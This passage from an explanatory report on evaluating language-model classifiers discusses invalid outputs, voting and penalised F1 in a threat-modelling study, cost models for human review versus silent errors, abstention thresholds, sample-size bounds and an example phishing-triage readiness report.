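| "Harmless" | Finds 9 of 20 threats, 4 false alarms | Finds 18 of 20 threats, 4 false alarms |
| "Threat" | Finds 19 of 20 threats, 4 false alarms | Finds 18 of 20 threats, 14 false alarms |

Defaulting to "threat" more than doubles the number of threats the first detector finds, but gives the second detector ten more false alarms and no benefit. The models' own answers are the same in every case. The evaluator should choose the default using practice data, since choosing it after seeing the test results would inflate the score. The evaluator should also publish how many labels came from the default.

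### Sampling and chat templates in the STRIDE study

In the STRIDE study, Pourhanifeh and colleagues ran each set-up ten times per threat under random sampling, which provides the data needed to examine voting. Across all 26 set-ups, 200 of the 1,560 sampled outputs (12.8%) were invalid, compared with 10.3% under greedy decoding.

Chat templates prevented invalid outputs in the larger models but not in the smaller ones. The three 8-billion-parameter models that have a template produced no invalid outputs in 360 sampled runs with it and 28 in 360 without it. The two smaller models that have one produced 64 in 240 runs with it and 57 in 240 without it. For these two models, the effect depended on the prompt:

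| Model | Prompt | Invalid without template | Invalid with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Zero-shot | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Few-shot | 11.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Zero-shot | 26.7% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Few-shot | 16.7% | 70.0% |

Pourhanifeh and colleagues conclude that templates generally help models follow instructions, which fits most of their results but not the few-shot results for these two models. A developer who plans to use a small model with sampling and worked examples should test it with and without the template.

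### What voting does to penalised F1

Pourhanifeh and colleagues combined the ten runs by assigning each threat every category that appeared in at least five of them. If no category reached five, they used the most frequent one, or several if there was a tie. They calculated F1 from these voted labels and multiplied it by the share of individual runs that were valid.

The problem is clearest for Foundation-Sec-8B, the cybersecurity model, with the few-shot prompt:

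| | Without chat template | With chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid runs | 25 of 60 (41.67%) | 0 of 60 |
| Threats with a voted answer | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| F1 of the voted labels | 64.86% | 64.71% |
| Published penalised F1 | 37.84% | 64.71% |

The penalized score of 37.84% is the F1 of 64.86% multiplied by one minus the invalid-output rate of 41.67%. The F1 measures voted answers to six threats, while the invalid-output rate measures 60 separate runs. Every threat had a voted answer, so a user of the voting system would get an F1 of 64.86%. The penalty would make sense if about 42% of the threats had no voted answer.

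The 37.84% doesn't describe a single run either. A single run would have a 41.67% chance of being invalid, but its F1 is unknown because voting may have corrected mistakes in individual runs. The evaluator would have to score each run separately to find the F1.

Mixing the two units can also reverse a comparison. Under greedy decoding, the same set-up failed on one threat. Counting that missing answer as an empty prediction gives greedy decoding an F1 of 2 × 10 / (23 + 14), or 54.1%, so voting scored higher, at 64.9%. If the penalised greedy F1 of 49.02% is used instead, voting seems to have made the model worse. Six threats are too few to show that voting scores higher in general.

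Voting also changed the score of Llama-3.2-1B-Tele-it, the small model that reached an F1 of 75% on two threats. With the same few-shot prompt, 60% of its runs were invalid, but the ten runs together produced an answer for every threat. The voted F1 over all six threats was 44.4%.

Voting can't supply an answer if every run fails. For Llama-3.2-1B with the few-shot prompt and the template, the published counts cover only five of the six threats, so one threat apparently had no valid run. The model's voted F1 is 30%, and a penalty for the missing threat would lower it to 25%. The published penalised score is 9% because its penalty counts invalid individual runs, which were 70% of the total.

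The voting rule also needs to specify how invalid runs count. With a threshold of five out of ten, an invalid run in effect counts against every category. Suppose six runs are invalid, all four valid runs choose tampering, and three of them also choose information disclosure. Neither category reaches five votes, so the fallback selects only tampering. If the threshold were half of the valid runs, both categories would pass. But a label could then depend on a single valid run, so it is sensible to require a minimum number of valid runs, such as five, and treat the voted answer as invalid if there are fewer.

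### Scoring the whole pipeline

The main score should measure the complete system that users will have, including its constraints, retries, default labels and votes. Both F1 and the invalid-output rate should be calculated on the final voted answers if the product takes ten votes, and on single runs if it runs the model once.

When only some of the models in a comparison have constrained output, the constraint could account for some of the difference in their scores. In *Likert or Not*, Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate how relevant documents were to a search. They enforced a schema for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro but not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 405B, because the feature was not available for those two at the time.

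The evaluator should also record the first attempt and which step produced each final label. Suppose a system makes one retry after an invalid output and then uses a default:

| Source of the final label | Items | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 900 | 720 | 80% |
| Retry | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Default label | 70 | 14 | 20% |
| Whole system | 1,000 | 749 | 74.9% |

The final invalid-output rate is 0%, and overall accuracy is fairly close to first-attempt accuracy. However, the default adds 14 correct labels and 56 silent errors, so the developer may prefer to send those 70 items to a person. First-attempt records also give an early warning of failures that the final invalid-output rate doesn't show. If a model update doubled the number of failed first attempts, that rate would still be 0%, but more labels would come from retries and defaults.

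The log should include the raw text of every attempt, the prompt and template, the schema, and the name and version of the constraint software. In Chavan's test, Llama-3.2-1B's content accuracy differed between two tools that enforced the same schemas, so changing the tool can change the score even if the model and prompt stay the same.

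## How to decide whether a model is ready for use

By this point an evaluator has several figures for each model, such as its all-items score, invalid-output rate, contradiction rate and reference-failure rate. To choose a model, the evaluator can combine these figures into one score or set a separate limit for each.

### One score or several limits

A single score makes it easy to rank many candidates. The STRIDE study, for example, used penalised F1 to rank all 26 of its set-ups. With several separate measures, one set-up is often better than another on some and worse on others, so ranking them requires deciding how much each measure matters.

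In a combined score, a good result on one measure can make up for an unacceptable result on another. Suppose a score averages accuracy with the share of references that are sound. A classifier that reaches 90% on both gets 90%, and so does one that labels every item correctly but invents a fifth of its references. If analysts copy those references into official reports, the second classifier is unusable. A separate limit on invented references would rule it out.

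Limits have drawbacks too. With a 2% limit on invalid outputs, a model with 2.1% fails and a model with 1.9% passes, although they hardly differ. Limits also don't help a reader choose between two models that both pass.

It therefore makes sense to apply the limits first and then rank the remaining models by cost. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for AI agents. It sets a reliability target, finds the cheapest arrangement of human review that reaches it, and tests that arrangement on cases not used to choose it. If no arrangement reaches the target, the agent does not qualify.

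### What silent errors and reviews cost

Ranking models by cost requires an estimate of what each kind of failure costs. Penalised scores already imply relative costs. In a single-label task, for example, 100 invalid outputs lower penalised micro F1 exactly as much as 100 wrong labels. But software can detect an invalid output and send the item to a person, whereas a wrong label goes unnoticed.

We can weigh invalid outputs and silent errors separately by counting each invalid output as one human review and each silent error as *k* reviews. Model A returns invalid outputs for 2% of 1,000 items and is 90% accurate on the rest. Model B returns invalid outputs for 12% and is 95% accurate on the rest.

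| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid outputs | 20 | 120 |
| Right labels | 882 | 836 |
| Silent errors | 98 | 44 |
| All-items accuracy | 88.2% | 83.6% |
| Cost in reviews | 20 + 98k | 120 + 44k |

Model A has the better all-items accuracy, but Model B can still be the better choice if silent errors are worse than reviews. If each silent error counts as *k* reviews, the total is 20 + 98*k* for Model A and 120 + 44*k* for Model B, so Model B has the lower total when *k* is more than 100/54, or about 1.85. When *k* is 5, the totals are equivalent to 510 reviews for Model A and 340 for Model B.

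A team can estimate *k* from its own records. If a review takes 4 minutes and discovering and undoing a wrong label takes 30, *k* is 7.5. Some mistakes, such as a missed attack that leads to a data breach, are much harder to quantify. But to choose between these two models, the team only has to agree whether *k* is above or below 1.85.

It is also useful to compare the models with having people review all 1,000 items. Model A is better than full human review only if *k*, the number of reviews equivalent to one silent error, is below 10, and Model B only if *k* is below 20. If *k* is above 20, neither model is worth using without further checks.

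These figures assume that reviewers never make mistakes. If they get 3% of items wrong, each review costs 1 + 0.03*k*, and the value of *k* at which Model B becomes cheaper rises from 1.85 to 1.96. If the cost of an error varies by class, each kind of mistake needs its own *k*.

### Leaving uncertain items to people

A system can reduce silent errors by withholding its least certain labels. Researchers call this selective classification, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) formally defines the two measures they use to describe it. Coverage is the share of items the system answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those items, which equals the error rate when every mistake counts equally. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with establishing the framework in 2010, including the trade-off between the two measures.

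The cost model gives a rule for when to withhold a label. If a label has probability *p* of being right, accepting it costs (1 − p)k on average, and reviewing it costs 1. Accepting it is therefore no more expensive than a review when

p ≥ 1 − 1/k

With *k* = 5, the system should accept labels that are at least 80% likely to be right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) extends this rule to reviewers who make mistakes. If a share *r* of items is still wrong after review, the threshold falls to 1 − r − 1/k, which is 75% when *k* = 5 and *r* = 5%.

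*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tested this approach on a public collection of 47,837 IT help desk tickets in eight categories. Gupta assigned a cost of 0 to a correct automatic decision, 1 to human sorting and 5 to a wrong decision. These costs were chosen for illustration, not measured at a real help desk. The table shows results for logistic regression, a simple trained classifier, on 9,567 test tickets.

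| Minimum confidence | Tickets sorted automatically | Accuracy on those tickets | Cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| 0.50 | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| 0.60 | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| 0.70 | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
| 0.80 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |

Gupta chose a threshold of 0.60 using separate calibration data, and it also had the lowest cost in the test. The rule gives a threshold of 80%, but this classifier's confidence scores understate its accuracy. The table implies that about 85% of labels with confidence between 0.60 and 0.70 were right, so accepting them saved money. Only about 73% of those between 0.50 and 0.60 were right. An evaluator therefore has to check how often labels at each confidence level are right before applying the rule.

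Gupta also gave 1,000 of the tickets to four language models, with and without examples, and asked each for a confidence score. The system sent unreadable answers and labels outside the list to a person. After Gupta corrected the scores using calibration data, no label reached 80% confidence in seven of the eight set-ups, so people would have had to sort every ticket. In the eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, the labels for 19 tickets reached 80%.

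The language models' confidence scores often contained little useful information. When given examples, GPT-4o-mini output a confidence of 100% for every ticket but was right on only 45.9% of them, so no confidence threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The best language model was right on 47.7% of the 1,000 tickets, compared with 87.9% for the best trained classifier. However, the trained classifiers were trained on 33,486 labelled tickets, while the language models were given at most 24 examples and category names without definitions. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how a newer model would do with a better prompt.

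Two models with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5 probably needed less because its mistakes were easier to identify from the information available to the review system.

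### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Instead of applying a threshold to a confidence score, an evaluator can tell the model how much a mistake costs and let it decide when to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose adding a confidence threshold *t* to each test question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

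p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.)

This scoring rule is equivalent to the cost model when the penalty is *k* − 1. With *k* = 5, the penalty is 4 points and the threshold is 80%. The table applies the rule to Models A and B and treats their invalid outputs as abstentions.

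| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.882 | 0.836 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.784 | 0.792 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.588 | 0.704 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.000 | 0.440 |

With no penalty, the score is all-items accuracy. With a penalty of 9, Model A scores the same as a system that never answers.

Scoring by accuracy alone can discourage useful safeguards. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested four frontier models on 4,326 factual questions, then added a check in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check lowered accuracy from 71% to 61% but cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the model's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

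When the prompts included the scoring rule, all four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the added check, all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

A high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model is following the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With this instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a training method intended to make models adjust their decisions to the threshold.

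Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, using a corrected estimate of whether each answer was right. This reliably controlled how many questions the system answered, but the results depended on the calibration data. When Moon calibrated the estimates on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the system scored worse at the 75% threshold than it would have by never answering. Calibration data should therefore come from the same kind of items that the product will receive.

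### How many items the test needs

A test with no failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If a model fails on a share *p* of items, independently, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* items is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Items tested, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
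|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If none of n items produces an invalid output, the 95% upper bound on the true invalid-output rate is about 3/n when n is more than about 30. Each greedy configuration in the STRIDE study had six outputs, so an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%. Running each of the six threats ten times would give 60 outputs, but these would show little about how the model would handle a seventh threat.

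The same calculation applies to accuracy on only the items a system answers. In Gupta's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on all 19 tickets it would have sorted automatically. The two-sided 95% interval for its accuracy on such tickets runs from 82.4% to 100%, so its true accuracy could be barely above the 80% needed to justify using it.

A small sample can be enough to reject a model that fails often. In the vulnerability study by Feng and colleagues, none of the eight models recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports when the prompt included an example. For a model that recognises 1 of 25, the upper bound on the recognition rate is about 18%. A larger sample would give a more precise figure, but a company that needs to identify low-severity reports already has enough evidence to reject these models. Feng and colleagues also found that every prompted set-up overestimated the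 severity of at least 45% of reports, which would move minor problems up the repair queue.

Testing many models makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. Suppose 20 models have failure rates exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The evaluator should therefore choose a model using one set of items and test it again on another.

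### Counting outputs that pass every check

Some products need outputs that combine a correct label, an explanation that supports it and a genuine, relevant reference. The evaluator should check each output for all of these and count only the outputs that pass every check. Chatrath and colleagues define success similarly, with a rule for each case that can require proper evidence and procedure as well as a correct result.

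Multiplying the separate pass rates gives the share of outputs that pass all three checks only if the failures are independent, and they rarely are. Suppose reviewers read 300 outputs in full. Twelve are invalid or abstentions, so they fail all three checks. The other 288 have 12 wrong labels, 3 explanations that contradict the label and 12 failed references.

| Check | Outputs that pass |
|---|---|
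| Right label | 276 (92%) |
| Explanation supports the label | 285 (95%) |
| Reference is genuine and relevant | 276 (92%) |
| All three | 271 (90.3%) |

Multiplying the three rates gives 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.92, or 80.4%, which is ten points too low because most of the failures occur in the same outputs. Eight of the 12 failed references and two of the three contradictions are in outputs with a wrong label, so only five outputs with a correct label fail another check.

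The separate rates show only that the joint rate is between 79% and 92%. It would be 79% if no output failed more than one check, and 92% if every output that failed any check also had a wrong or missing label. If the product needs at least 85% of outputs to pass every check, someone who multiplied the rates would wrongly reject this model.

### An example report

The company in this invented report wants to sort suspicious emails forwarded by its staff. The model labels each message as phishing, spam or harmless, gives a reason and cites a rule from the company's security policy. It can also answer "cannot determine". Software deletes spam, returns harmless messages to the employee and blocks the senders of phishing messages. The company receives 2,000 messages a day. Its security team can review 200 of them and reserves 50 of those reviews for spot checks.

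The test uses 1,000 messages drawn at random from the previous month, none of which the developers used to design the prompt or the parser.

| True class | Phishing | Spam | Harmless | Cannot determine | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (200) | 176 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Spam (500) | 5 | 468 | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| Harmless (300) | 4 | 9 | 276 | 8 | 3 |

The model labels 960 of 1,000 messages and gets 40 of those 960 wrong. Its coverage is therefore 96%, its error rate on answered messages is 4.2%, and its all-items accuracy is 92%. Reviewers also read a random sample of 300 outputs in full, and the previous table shows the results.

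The company set its limits before the test. A limit counts as met only if the one-sided 95% bound is within it.

| Requirement | Limit | Result | 95% bound | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing labelled as spam or harmless | At most 6% of phishing | 10 of 200 (5.0%) | 8.3% | Not shown |
| Wrong labels | At most 6% of messages | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 5.2% | Yes |
| Invalid outputs | At most 2% of messages | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 1.9% | Yes |
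| Messages sent to a person | At most 7.5% of messages | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 5.2% | Yes |
| Outputs that pass every check | At least 85% of outputs | 271 of 300 (90.3%) | 87% | Yes |

The company estimates that a missed phishing message costs as much as 20 reviews and any other wrong label as much as 2. The total cost for 1,000 messages is 40 + 10 × 20 + 30 × 2 = 300 reviews, compared with 1,000 for checking every message by hand.

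The low cost and the 92% accuracy both favour the model, but the test doesn't show that it misses few enough phishing messages. The company therefore won't let it delete or return messages on its own yet. The company will run the model alongside its existing filter, without acting on the labels, and collect more phishing messages. If the model keeps missing 5% of them, the company will need about 1,600 phishing messages to show that the true miss rate is below 6%, and improving the model might be quicker than collecting that many.

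### A decision procedure

An evaluator can reach a decision like this in seven steps:

1. Write down what will happen to each label, and to items with no label.
2. Estimate the cost of each kind of mistake and set the limits, with separate limits for classes where mistakes are especially harmful.
3. Work out how many items each limit requires, and collect enough examples of rare classes.
4. Choose the prompt, parser and confidence threshold on practice data, then make no further changes.
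5. Test the complete system on new items, including any retries and constraints, and compare the bounds with the limits, both overall and by class.
6. Check that reviewers can handle the items they will receive.
7. Rank the systems that pass by cost, and compare the cheapest with human review and with a simple trained classifier.

If a system fails to meet a limit, the evaluator can consider a narrower use. A model might be accurate enough to block phishing senders but not to return messages as harmless. The evaluator should test the narrower use on new items too.

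Limited review capacity can change the best threshold. In Gupta's test, the cheapest threshold sent 29.5% of tickets to people. A help desk that could sort only 20% by hand would have to lower the threshold to 0.50, which would raise the error rate on automatically sorted tickets from 5.0% to 7.9%. Demand can also rise suddenly. If a phishing campaign raised the company's volume to 5,000 messages in a day, the model would send about 200 to people, more than the 150 they could review. The company needs a plan for such days, for example holding messages until someone can read them. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) studies the related problem of choosing which answers to inspect so that wrong ones don't go unreviewed.

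After release, the company can count invalid outputs every day without knowing the right labels. It should expect about 24 a day, and chance alone would produce more than 40 on roughly one day in a thousand. A count above 40 probably means the model, the prompt or the incoming messages have changed.

Silent errors are harder to monitor because someone has to find them by reading messages the model has already labelled. If the security team checks 50 of these at random each day, it should expect to find about two errors a day, or 15 a week. If the error rate doubled, the change would be hard to notice in one day but fairly clear after a week. The checks would find only about one missed phishing message every two days, so a rise in these misses would take longer to detect. The company should also repeat the full test whenever the model's provider releases a new version.

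### Whether the STRIDE models could work alone

Pourhanifeh and colleagues conclude that people should not trust the models they tested to do threat modelling autonomously, even when a model has a reasonable F1. Under greedy decoding, even their best set-up, Llama-3.1-8B with a few-shot prompt and no chat template, made 10 wrong decisions out of 36 (28%). It found 11 of the 14 true labels, missed 3 and added 7 false ones.

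Suppose a company allowed at most 10% of decisions to be wrong. If the decisions were independent, a model exactly at that limit would make 10 or more mistakes in 36 only about 0.2% of the time. The evidence that this model exceeds the limit is weaker than that figure suggests, because each threat accounts for six related decisions and some of the reference labels are debatable. But this set-up was the best of 26 tested on the same six threats, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

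Pourhanifeh and colleagues base their conclusion partly on severe failures, such as invented categories and contradictory explanations. These are good reasons to reject some of the smaller models. But the best set-up had no invalid outputs in its six greedy runs or its 60 sampled runs, so the main reason to reject it is its wrong labels. It also never abstained, so an analyst could not tell from its answers which threats to check and would have to review every one to catch the 10 mistakes.

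The study doesn't show whether such a model could help an analyst who reviews everything. That would require measuring how much time the model saves and how often analysts accept its mistakes. A newer model would also need its own test. To show that it makes a mistake on at most 5% of threats, an evaluator would have to test it on at least 59 threats if it got every category right, and on more if it made any mistakes.
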